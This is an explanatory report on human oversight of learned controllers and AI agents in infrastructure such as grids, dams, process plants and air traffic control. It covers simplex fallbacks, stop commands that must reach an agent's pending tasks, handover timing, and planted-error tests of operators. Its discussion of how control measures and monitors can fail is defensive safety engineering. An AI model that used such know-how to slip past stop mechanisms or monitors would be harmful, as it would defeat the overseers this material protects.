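Engineers use physics and records of past events to estimate how much time there is to respond. They then compare this with how long operators take in unannounced drills at a busy hour. Asking operators how long they think they would need is a poor substitute for drills.

Whether a control decision is reversible depends on its effects as well as the command. A breaker that opened by mistake can close again in seconds, but that does not undo any harm to a patient whose breathing machine stopped in the meantime. Engineers should therefore rehearse the return to the earlier state, time it, and list any damage that would remain.

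To find the worst outcome, assessors assume that the controller gives the most harmful command its equipment and permissions allow, at the worst moment. Teams at process plants do this in hazard studies, going through the pipes and vessels and asking what would happen with too much flow, too little, none, or flow in the wrong direction. The worst outcome depends partly on how the equipment is designed. For example, a narrower inlet pipe limits how fast any program can overfill a tank.

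Test coverage is the property that people most easily overestimate. If a controller passes n realistic trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 3,000 years if ten real emergencies occur each year. A simulator can run that many trials in days, but the results apply only to the extent that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. Engineers can test a fixed rule that uses one measurement across its whole range. A learned controller that uses 50 measurements has 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of inputs even if each measurement is divided into just ten bands. That is too many to test, so engineers also need to know how often the plant operates outside the conditions they tested.

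To check whether wrong actions are detectable, engineers can introduce faults, such as a frozen sensor or two swapped readings, and record what detects them and how soon. A fallback counts only if staff have recently run the real system on it, since a manual mode that nobody has used for five years may not work in practice.

Adding the six properties into a single score would be a mistake, because a high mark for speed could cancel out a catastrophic worst case. Speed determines whether a person can take part at all, while the other five determine how far to trust a device to act alone and what kind of device it should be. If a decision is too fast for people, irreversible and poorly tested, neither people nor software can handle it safely, so the better remedy is to change the physical system.

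### One accident in ten thousand years

Safety engineers seldom try to prove that a controller will never fail. They assume that it will, and put independent layers of protection between the failure and the harm. Suppose a fault in a chemical plant's level controller starts to overfill a tank once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm calls an operator, who fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the operator fails, a separate shutdown system closes the inlet, and it fails one time in a hundred. The expected number of spills is

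0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. The plant then compares this figure with the risk it is prepared to accept for a spill of that size, and adds a layer if the figure is too high.

The calculation also shows how layers of protection limit the damage from a controller that nobody fully trusts. If a learned controller replaced the old one and started to overfill the tank once a year, spills would become ten times as frequent, at one every 1,000 years. That rate might be unacceptable, but the plant could at least estimate it without understanding how the learned controller works.

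Safety integrity levels grade the reliability of automatic safety functions. For equipment that rarely has to act, level 1 means that it fails between one in ten and one in a hundred times when needed. Each higher level, up to level 4, is ten times stricter. The shutdown system in the example is on the border between levels 1 and 2, and it needs maintenance to stay there. If it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The chance that the system is broken when the plant needs it is then about 0.02 × 0.5, or one in a hundred. With a test every five years, the chance is one in twenty, and expected spills rise fivefold. The levels also require disciplined design and documentation, which are hard to supply for a model whose behaviour is learned from data.

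### When the operator counts as a layer

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that one layer's failure does not make the next more likely. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown system share a level sensor, which causes half of the shutdown system's failures. In 0.5 per cent of emergencies, the sensor is stuck, so the operator hears no alarm and the shutdown system does nothing. In the other 99.5 per cent, the probability that both layers fail is about 0.1 × 0.005. The total probability is about 0.0055 instead of 0.001, which gives one spill in roughly 1,800 years. A second sensor would reduce this risk far more than a better shutdown valve, which would hardly change it.

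An operator can lack independence in other ways too. If the operator's own mistake started the overfilling, the misunderstanding behind it may also prevent a correct response. Closing the inlet by hand won't work if the inlet valve has jammed.

The time available to the operator matters just as much. If the alarm sounds ten minutes before the spill and the operator needs thirty minutes to reach the valve, the operator fails every time, so the factor of 0.1 becomes 1 and the plant can expect a spill every 1,000 years. Even with enough time, one failure in ten is only an assumption until drills confirm it. Boeing's assessors showed the danger of relying on such an assumption without testing it properly.

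International standards bodies have begun to apply this approach to AI. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only if the system can still be monitored and interrupted, and can transfer control in time. A relay that acts within a second cannot transfer control to a person in time, so it can meet this condition only by transferring control to another device.

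### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a simplex architecture, a complex controller does the everyday work while a simple one that engineers have verified stands by. A switch gives control to the simple one when the system reaches a set boundary, which can happen before anything goes wrong.

The boundary has to leave the simple controller enough room to prevent the harm. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formal version of the rule. Let F(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow if the learned controller takes action a in state s, and let D be the set of states that the safety controller can still handle at the next step. The action is allowed only if

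F(s, a) ⊆ D

which means that every possible next state lies within D. One bad possibility is enough to rule the action out, however unlikely it is.

Suppose a learned controller can admit up to 60 litres a second to the town's water tank. If the town draws nothing, the level rises 7.2 centimetres a minute. A switching program checks a separate gauge once a minute, and the valve takes up to a minute to close, so the level could rise 14.4 centimetres after the last satisfactory check. The program must therefore switch to the old formula at a boundary no higher than about 3.85 metres in the four-metre tank. At that level the formula gives a negative inflow, which shuts the valve, and afterwards it brings the tank back to three metres. If the valve took five minutes to close, the boundary would have to be about 3.56 metres, leaving the learned controller a smaller range of levels to work in.

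This guarantee depends on the list of possible next states being complete. If rain can also enter through a broken roof and the list leaves that out, the level may rise further than the calculation allows. The arrangement also needs a fallback that works from whatever state the system is in. A tank has one, but a dam in flood may have no safe setting, because both holding and releasing the water can do harm.

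*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a fallback controller that provably reaches its goal with a learned controller, to improve performance while preserving that guarantee. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), plants typically need a controller to respect limits at every step, both during training and in service, but standard training methods mainly aim to satisfy those limits on average once training is over. A reactor could meet its temperature limit on average and still exceed it regularly.

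An earlier question is whether to put a trained controller into service at all. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a test designed to control the probability of a "false go", which is approving a controller that should have stayed out of service. Conventional control is the fallback. The trials used a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. The paper attributes the rarity of learned controllers in industry to the lack of such certification, which is consistent with the difficulty of giving them an integrity level.

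### What the agencies advise

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety as well as timing. They warned that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because such models can produce plausible but false information. They also list problems of timing and certification. Models may well become more reliable, but that alone would not solve these other problems.

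The guidance recommends thresholds for reverting to non-AI control when an AI system's performance or safety falls too low. It gives no figures, so each operator has to choose them. For the water tank, the safety threshold could be the 3.85-metre boundary, and the performance threshold could be a demand forecast that is wrong by more than a fifth for two days running. The performance threshold would catch a drifting model long before the tank is in danger. The agencies also suggest that operators could move from fixed safety thresholds to anomaly-detection software as they gain experience. Adding such software seems sensible, but replacing the fixed thresholds with it would be risky because a detector trained on the same data as the controller may miss the same faults.

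Before any testing, the agencies' voluntary guidance is that operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. They recommend testing first on purpose-built test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only after that in the working plant.

Keeping a human in the loop is too crude a rule to apply to every process. When a system must act within a second, waiting for approval makes the action late, so the advice only makes sense if it leaves such decisions to fixed logic. The same rule would also apply equally to a valve that can slightly overheat a building and one that can flood a street.

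### Learned controllers already in service

The case for more autonomy rests on plants where learned controllers already operate equipment without human approval. One is the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Two valves on its distillation column were too difficult for conventional automation, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa (2023), the control-systems company that supplied the new controller, reports that it was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) and ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. After a maintenance shutdown it ran for most of a year, and ENEOS then adopted it permanently. Compared with manual control, it reduced the steam needed to maintain the liquid level by 40 per cent.

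That figure comes from companies with an interest in the result. It compares the new controller with past manual operation and covers only the steam used for that one purpose. But the controller has worked through summer and winter, which is stronger evidence than a simulation could provide.

The companies introduced the AI controller in stages. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, it learned on a plant simulator, then operators entered its proposals by hand before it was allowed to move the valves itself. The plant kept its separate safety equipment, and staff can stop the AI and return to normal control. During the 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who can't tell a clever move from a faulty one can't supervise the controller well, so the plant's safety depends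 more on the other safeguards than on their supervision.

A larger installation followed at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the removal of acid gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and about 5 per cent in power use, though the evaluation was still under way. Here too, the engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions.

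The measurements are better for cooling systems. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller, so both faced similar weather. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

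Every five minutes, the controller considered 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those predicted to break one of 24 limits, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building's own system checked each action for safety and could switch back to the old rules. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within the limits, but small violations were acceptable. Alternating daily between the controller and the old rules also tested the fallback every other day.

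*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as evidence from two live field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms it. Grid operators have handed over less control. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

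Each of these plants and buildings kept its conventional control or safety equipment. The cooling systems were also slow, and a mistake there would mostly have reduced comfort or wasted energy. The results are therefore good evidence for letting learned controllers run similar processes, but weak evidence for using them on anything fast or irreversible. They also show that the agencies' caution should not become a ban, because requiring approval for every valve movement at Yokkaichi would have restored much of the workload that the controller removed.

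Plants may soon face this choice more often. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in the company's main plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants that install it should first examine which of their decisions suit AI control.

### Five decisions compared

The table applies the properties to five decisions. The times are typical ones, and a real utility would have to establish its own.

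| Decision | Time available | Can operators reverse it? | Worst result of a wrong action | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfrequency relay cuts off feeders | A second or two | Yes, within minutes or hours | Needless local outage | Out of the loop |
| Switching equipment to control voltage | Seconds to minutes | Yes, quickly | Voltage moves further from normal and generators trip | On the loop |
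| Carrying out a recommended grid reconfiguration | Minutes | Usually | Overloads spread to other lines | In the loop |
| Releasing water from a dam above a town | Usually hours | No | Deaths downstream | In the loop, with a narrow exception |
| Restoring power to a damaged line | No physical deadline | No, if someone is hurt | Electrocution or fire | In the loop |

The underfrequency relay suits automation because nobody could approve its action in time and a fixed rule works well. It responds to one measurement, so engineers can test its whole range on a bench. If the first group of relays cuts too little load, further groups with lower thresholds act, and a needless cut is obvious at once. People still set the thresholds and list the feeders to disconnect. By the legitimacy argument, a publicly accountable body should decide who is on that list.

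Engineers would disagree about whether the list should stay fixed from hour to hour. On a sunny day, a feeder with many rooftop solar panels may be sending power into the grid, so cutting it off would make the shortage worse. Adaptive software could choose feeders by how much power each is drawing at the time, but it would depend on measurements and communications that might fail in the same emergency. A reasonable compromise is for software to update the list every few minutes under the public body's rules, while the relay stores the last valid list and disconnects feeders on its own.

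**Voltage switching.** In the Iberian blackout, manual switching was too slow for the final minute. Reconnecting or disconnecting a reactor is a good candidate for automation because it is easy to reverse and its effect on the voltage shows within seconds. The main danger is repeated switching, or two devices that keep reacting to each other. Fixed logic should therefore act after a short delay, stop after a set number of operations and alert the operator, who can override it at any time.

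People disagree about who or what should coordinate the devices. A device that responds to the voltage at its own substation keeps working when communications fail. A central program can account for the whole network, but it adds a point of failure that all the devices share. A learned controller might improve on either approach, and of the five decisions this is probably the most suitable for one, provided that fixed logic takes over at a boundary.

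In a recommended reconfiguration, a program proposes changing which power lines connect to each other to relieve an overload. The grid's condition may be new, but a simulator can check the proposal before anyone carries it out. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators at RTE, the French transmission company, already validate their own solutions this way. They want an assistant to recommend actions and the operator to decide, because they think only people can currently provide the coordination, accountability and explanations that a large grid requires.

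Switching connections is quick, but Marot and colleagues point out that starting a power station can take hours. The program therefore has to make its proposal early enough for the operator to choose an alternative, because the operator's approval means little once switching is the only remedy left.

A serious objection to requiring human approval is that operators will end up approving whatever the program proposes as decisions on a crowded grid become more numerous and interdependent. Whether approval helps depends on whether operators can properly check the proposals, which a control room could test in a simulator. The control room could then let the program make small, reversible changes under supervision, without approval for each one, if those changes have passed the simulator many times. Large or unfamiliar changes should still need approval.

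Once a dam gate releases water, operators cannot get it back. In October 2020, a spillway gate at the Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver opened unexpectedly, and the surge killed two people on the river below. Metro Vancouver, which operates the dam, attributed the opening to human error in programming the gate's control system. A person should therefore approve each release after sounding the warnings and checking the river, and a separate system with fixed rules should limit how far and how fast the gate can open. Forecasting software can help by proposing smaller, earlier releases.

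Keeping a gate closed can also kill people, because some dams can fail when water flows over the top. Extreme floods are rare, so operators have little experience of them and models have little data on them. Some engineers would accept automatic opening at a set water level if nobody responds, particularly at remote dams where a storm could cut off communications. Others consider a false opening more dangerous and would pay for permanent staff or an overflow channel without gates. Automatic opening seems justified only as a last resort, with independent level gauges that must agree before the gate opens, a gradual release and sirens that work without the control room. An ungated channel is better where it is affordable, because it works without software or a person to respond.

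Automatic equipment routinely restores power to overhead lines within seconds of a fault, because many faults, such as lightning strikes, clear by themselves. If a line is known or suspected to be damaged, however, approval to restore power should depend on a report from the crew at the site. The control room's instruments may not show that a wire is on the ground or that someone is touching it, so an operator who relies on the same instruments as the program adds little protection. A physical lock should also prevent anyone from energising the line while the crew works. Leaving the line dead is a dependable fallback for the people near it, though customers may suffer from a long outage.

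Sharma and Pursiainen assign service restoration in general to human-in-the-loop control. Many distribution engineers would find that too broad, since automatic switches can isolate the damaged section and reconnect undamaged ones by another route in about a minute. They would also disagree about automatic attempts to re-energise a line in dry, windy weather, when a spark can start a wildfire. Switching those attempts off reduces the fire risk but turns brief interruptions into outages that last until a crew inspects the line.

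## Designing human oversight that works

Giving a person final authority over a dam release achieves little if that person cannot see the river or has no working control over the gate. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and hold that a person can do this reliably only if they meet four conditions. The person must have an available action that can avert the harm (causal power), know about the danger and the action (epistemic access), be in a state to carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

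How much of each is enough depends on the job, so Sterz and colleagues leave that open. For a control room, the conditions translate roughly as follows:

| Condition | What the control room has to provide | A common way to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Commands that reach the equipment in time, and the authority to use them | A stop button that halts the software but not the pump |
| Epistemic access | Measurements that do not come through the controller, predicted effects, the time left | A recommendation without the data behind it |
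| Self-control | Shifts and workloads that let an ordinary person stay attentive | Hours of watching a figure that never changes |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and reporting rules that do not penalise caution | A bonus for throughput |

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A control room that gives operators all three therefore also protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for failures they had little control over.

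The conditions for effective oversight interact. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe participants' perceptions, not their performance, but they suggest that better information alone may not make operators feel informed if their actions can't affect the outcome.

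Intentions are the hardest condition to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with a conflicting interest from overseeing badly, but argues that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely. Employers can at least avoid creating the conflict, for example by not judging grid operators on the cost of remedies they have to approve. Sterz and colleagues note that reporting rules can also weaken oversight, because people who must file a report after overruling a system may let a bad output pass for fear that they cannot justify the refusal. A utility could ask for a short explanation of randomly chosen approvals as well as refusals, so that operators cannot count on avoiding an explanation by approving.

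### What the operator needs to see

Suppose a program proposes to relieve an overloaded power line, A, by opening a breaker. A display that shows only the proposal and an approval button leaves the operator to guess or to start the analysis from scratch. A better one would show:

- the proposal: open breaker 12
- the predicted effect: load on line A falls from 108 to 91 per cent of its limit, and load on line B rises from 70 to 88
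- the confidence: in past cases like this one, 95 per cent of predictions were within 4 percentage points
- an alternative: start a hydroelectric unit, which takes 25 minutes and leaves line B alone
- the effect of doing nothing, and the latest time at which each remedy can start.

These figures show the operator that the plan moves the problem towards line B, so the operator can ask whether anything else is about to load that line. The display should also give the age and source of each measurement, since a burst of switching can make a prediction out of date. Mussi and colleagues add that operators must know which actions are available, because some equipment has to cool down before it can switch again.

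The order in which information appears also affects judgement. A recommendation acts as an anchor, drawing attention to evidence that agrees with it. When there is time, the software can show the overload first, let the operator form a view, and then show its proposal. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think for themselves first partly counters anchoring, though people like such systems less. In a two-minute emergency, the harm from the delay would outweigh the benefit of an independent view.

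### Three ways of working at TenneT

What the screen should show also depends on the time available. Koster and colleagues studied this at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's. In two control-room sessions, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. The researchers then wrote scenarios of future use and mapped each on a timeline, marking what the operator and the software would detect, decide and do. They also recorded whether each step concerned physical equipment, a particular plan, a trade-off or the operator's overall view of the situation. Finally, they sketched an interface based on TenneT's GridOptions tool, which so far advises operators but takes little input from them.

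The sessions showed that as an event approaches, forecasts become more certain but there is less time to act. Koster and colleagues therefore designed three ways of working.

After an unplanned outage, the operator tells the software which region to search and sets a five-minute limit. The software optimises within those constraints and shows the resulting plans with their trade-offs, and the operator adopts one. Restricting the search makes it faster and builds the operator's knowledge into the plans from the start.

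The operator and the software build a plan step by step, hours in advance. The operator might fix one substation's configuration because it appears in most of the good solutions, then use the software to resolve the remaining congestion. After the operator adopts a set of plans, the software keeps testing them against new forecasts and raises an alert when they are no longer effective.

Weather forecasts made a day ahead may point to congestion in different places. The operator picks two that differ, asks the software for remedies for each, and has it test each remedy against the other forecast. Even if one remedy works for both, the operator may wait, because there is still time to learn more.

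The proposed screen puts all of this on a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. One panel shows expected congestion, a second shows the plans the operator has pinned and how well each layer works, and a third shows the calculations the operator has requested. The third panel is there because the design lets operators make repeated requests, which can produce more results than anyone can compare.

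Two sessions at one company are enough to show that a single fixed screen would suit these operators badly. Koster and colleagues did not test the new design against the existing tool, so their study does not show whether it leads to better decisions. A fair test would give operators the same simulated outages with each interface and count the faulty plans they adopt and the sound ones they reject.

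### Alarms worth answering

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Alarms mainly help with noticing, but they stop helping when there are too many. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

Setting an alarm limit means trading missed faults against false alarms. Suppose a pump develops about 10 faults in 10,000 hours. A sensitive alarm catches 95 per cent of them but sounds in 2 per cent of the normal hours. That gives 9 or 10 real alarms and about 200 false ones, and an operator soon learns that the alarm is nearly always false. A stricter limit might catch 8 of the faults and sound falsely 10 times. Almost half of its alarms would be real, but it would miss two faults.

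The stricter limit is better if something else, such as an automatic cut-out, deals with the missed faults. If a missed fault could kill someone, the engineers should look for a better signal instead of accepting either limit. If the process is slow, requiring the reading to stay high for a minute, or two separate sensors to agree, can remove false alarms with little downside. Each alarm should also have a defined response. Messages that require no action should go in a log so that operators don't overlook the ones that do.

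### Warning and handover

An operator who may have to take over from a controller needs to know about its difficulties before it fails. One approach is to bring in the operator when the controller's uncertainty is high. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The software proceeds if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For certain tasks, people choose more accurately from this set than from all the possible answers.

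The 95 per cent figure holds only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. A controller can assign high confidence to a wrong forecast during a flood unlike any in its data, so the early warning should not depend only on the controller's own confidence estimate. Engineers can add simple checks that don't rely on the model, such as whether today's measurements fall outside the range of the training data, whether recent forecast errors are larger than usual, and whether two gauges give conflicting readings.

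The warning also has to leave the operator enough time. Suppose a line becomes overloaded at 14:00, its protection will disconnect it at 14:20, and the remedy takes six minutes to carry out. The last time to decide is then 14:14. If drills show that operators need two minutes to notice a warning, five to understand the problem and three to choose, then

latest warning = 14:20 − 6 minutes − (2 + 5 + 3) minutes = 14:04.

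Suppose a problem must be solved by 14:14 and an operator needs ten minutes to solve it. If the controller keeps trying its own solutions until 14:12, the operator has only two minutes left. The controller should hand over by 14:04, even if it still has a fair chance of succeeding, or else revert to a fallback that needs no person. Because operators vary, the ten-minute estimate should be based on the slower responses in drills, not the average.

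A good handover also includes a short account of what the controller has changed, what those changes were meant to achieve and which commands are still in progress. The controller should hold the system steady until the operator confirms taking control. Without that confirmation, the controller may stop managing the system while the operator assumes it is still doing so.

### Stopping what is already in the queue

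An operator can usually stop a fixed-logic controller by disconnecting its output, but an AI agent may already have passed instructions to other programs that will carry them out later. Suppose an agent managing a town's water supply has scheduled a lower set point for 23:00, a pump start for 02:00 and a valve closure for 05:00. At 01:00 an operator notices something odd and presses stop. If the command halts only the agent, the pump still starts an hour later, because the instruction is already in the pump's own scheduler.

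A command to stop an AI agent must reach every task it has pending (Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*). Engineers can label every instruction with the task it came from, so that one command can stop them all, including instructions from any other agents that the first one created. The stop command should also withdraw the agent's permission to issue new commands, through a mechanism that the agent cannot alter.

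Cancelling all of an agent's remaining steps at once can be dangerous. If the agent has closed one valve and was about to open another, cancelling the second step may leave a pump running against a closed pipe. Each sequence needs points where it can safely end, and a fallback for the equipment if the sequence stops anywhere else. After a stop, the screen should list which steps the agent completed, which were cancelled and which cannot be undone. Measurements from the plant should confirm that the pump is off.

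Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes testing first what happens when the stop command fails, and capping what an agent can do without a person's approval. Starting with failure is sensible because it shows whether staff can isolate the equipment another way and how much damage the agent can do in the meantime, whereas a successful stop shows only that the command worked that day. A limit on pump speed or on the number of valves the agent may move still applies when staff cannot stop the agent.

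### Enough people, with enough practice

A control room also needs a limit on how many requests the automation can send people at once. The backlog in San Francisco shows why designers should decide beforehand what happens to requests that nobody has time to check. The controller might pass them to a colleague or switch to a cautious mode that generates fewer requests.

Air traffic control has long adjusted the work to the people available. Supervisors split a crowded sector of airspace between controllers and merge quiet ones. When that is not enough, the organisation can reduce traffic. On 8 September 2026, a software fault stopped the flight data system of NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control. The company restricted flights and handled 6,094 of the roughly 8,000 it had expected that day (NATS, 2026). Its own preliminary judgement is that standard procedures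 and the training of controllers and engineers kept every aircraft safe. More than 2,000 flights were still delayed, cancelled or diverted, and a fallback that people can manage often causes this kind of disruption. A power grid can't turn demand away so easily, so spare staff and simpler automatic modes are more valuable there.

Failures are too rare to keep operators in practice at manual control. If a fault that requires it happens once every two years, and two operators out of a team of ten are on shift each time, each operator handles one per decade on average. The control room therefore has to schedule manual operation. Operators can run slow processes that tolerate mistakes by hand in the real plant, for example for one shift a month at a quiet time, which also tests the manual fallback. They should practise dangerous situations in a simulator. Manual running will usually waste some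 energy or output, and managers should budget for that as they would for maintenance, or the practice will be the first thing cut in a busy month.

### From shadow running to bounded action

A new controller should gain authority in stages. In shadow running, it receives live data and computes commands that go nowhere while operators do the work. It then makes recommendations, which operators carry out or refuse. Finally it acts by itself within tight limits. Each stage answers a question that the previous one could not, so the conditions for moving on differ. For a learned controller that switches reactors to manage grid voltage, they might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

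| Stage | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 3,000 commands in a row, including days of high voltage, breach no limit when replayed in a simulator | A replayed command would have tripped a generator |
| Recommendations | Operators catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors, and voltage stays in range as often as before | They catch fewer than 60 per cent, or checks take longer than the time available |
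| Bounded action: one reactor at a time, four operations an hour, two substations | A full year passes with no breach and every stop test succeeds | Any breach, any failed stop test or any change to the model |

In a shadow run, the operators' commands take effect and the controller's do not, so nobody sees what the controller's choices would have done to the grid or how well it would have handled the results. Evaluators therefore need to replay the controller's commands in a simulator. Counting how often the controller agrees with the operators is less useful, because the cases that matter are the disagreements, and the operators may be wrong in some of them.

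Operators can help collect evidence during the recommendation stage. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a control room at the physics laboratory CERN, would have them mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect on the alert panel. It also calls for testing the assistant in a laboratory before a pilot in routine operation, and for measuring its effect on workload. Marking suggestions takes little effort, but an operator who fails to notice an error will mark the suggestion as correct, so somebody has to recheck a sample.

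The most demanding example of written criteria comes from British air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a simulated version of the practical exam that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Each agent handled three half-hour scenarios it had not seen before. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor judged safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The simulator, described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), lets qualified controllers question an agent, step in during a run and replay it afterwards.

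In January 2025, an agent named Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, failed in all four areas. Its developers revised it using the assessors' comments, and in August it passed everything except safety. The assessor failed it on safety because it gave one unsafe instruction and in six cases did not ensure separation, which means directing aircraft so that they will stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. Hawk had never let two aircraft come closer than the permitted distance, so it would have passed a safety test that counted only near misses. The equivalent for a grid or a water system is to check whether a controller keeps a margin as well as whether it breached a limit.

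In the trainee examination, expert assessors have no fixed pass mark and weigh isolated errors against patterns of error. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by people and some by software. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they were about as consistent in judging the software as in judging people. This level of agreement is good enough to find a recurring weakness, but a borderline promotion should not depend on one examiner.

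A controller does not have to reach the last stage. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners, mostly about software engineering. It concludes that more autonomy is not inherently better, and proposes that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and oversee it. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a useful corrective to project plans that count it as a failure if a controller never moves beyond giving advice. A small utility with one engineer on call at night may be right to stop at recommendations.

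### Testing the people who watch

A utility needs to test how well its operators oversee the automated controller, as well as the controller itself. The most direct way is to plant errors and see who catches them. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. A control room can insert faulty proposals among the controller's real ones, provided that a separate safeguard stops them from reaching the equipment if an operator approves them. Utilities should run more dangerous tests only in a simulator.

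The test needs enough planted errors to give a reasonably precise catch rate. If operators catch 30 of 40, the catch rate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 60 to 86 per cent. People also find targets more reliably when targets are common, so a test with one error in twenty proposals will tend to overstate how well the same people do when real errors come once in a thousand. Spreading the planted errors thinly over several months takes longer but gives a more accurate figure.

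Drills should include sensor failures. An instructor can freeze one pressure reading or swap two others in the simulator, and trigger the misleading alarms the fault would cause. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out such alarms. The instructor then records how long the operators take to notice, whether they find the right cause and what they do. In some drills, the automation should behave correctly while an alarm is false. Otherwise operators can score well by always overruling the automation, and the test won't measure the harm this does when the automation is right. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with system errors makes people better at spotting them later, so the drills also train operators.

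Operators' response times should be measured under load and reported as the share of checks that missed the deadline, because the average can be well within the limit even when many checks are late. For example, an operator with a two-minute limit might average 80 seconds per proposal but exceed the limit on five proposals in a batch of twenty, making a quarter of the checks late. Managers should use this figure to change staffing and screens before they use it to judge individuals, because operators who fear the results will learn to approve proposals quickly.

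### Ten refusals in a thousand

Many organisations track how often operators override the automation, because the figure is easy to collect. It is also easy to misread. Here are two imaginary control rooms, each with 1,000 proposals and 10 refusals:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 9 | 5 |
| Sound proposals refused | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 45 |

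Suppose operators in two control rooms each override the software in 1 per cent of cases. Room A has good software and excellent operators, while in room B nearly every error gets through. We would expect a very low override rate if the software is accurate, but automation bias, a lack of time or an awkward form for refusing the software's decisions would also produce one.

The override rate becomes informative when combined with an independent count of errors. If operators refused ten of 1,000 proposals and a later review finds that 50 were wrong, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. Planted errors can also help explain why overrides fall after a software update. If operators still catch as many planted errors as before, the software has probably improved, but if they catch fewer, they may have stopped checking.

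Reviewers also need to know whether each override was right, which they can estimate by replaying the situation with the rejected proposal. They should also replay a random sample of approvals. If they looked only at overrides, they would find the five sound proposals that room B refused but miss the 45 bad ones it approved.

### Who acts on the findings

When an operator rejects a bad proposal from an automated system, the fault that produced it remains. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer deal with individual outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff check the system against rules and contracts. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields. Small teams then tried it out by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including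 air traffic control.

In that example, a controller who receives a recommended flight path can accept it, modify it, override it, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, disable the function or escalate the problem. Grid operators could use all six options, rather than only approving or refusing. Experienced supervisors, safety engineers and developers review the logs for recurring errors and can replay incidents. Compliance staff can suspend the system. Changes to the system often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they take effect, and basic backup equipment lets aircraft land if everything else fails.

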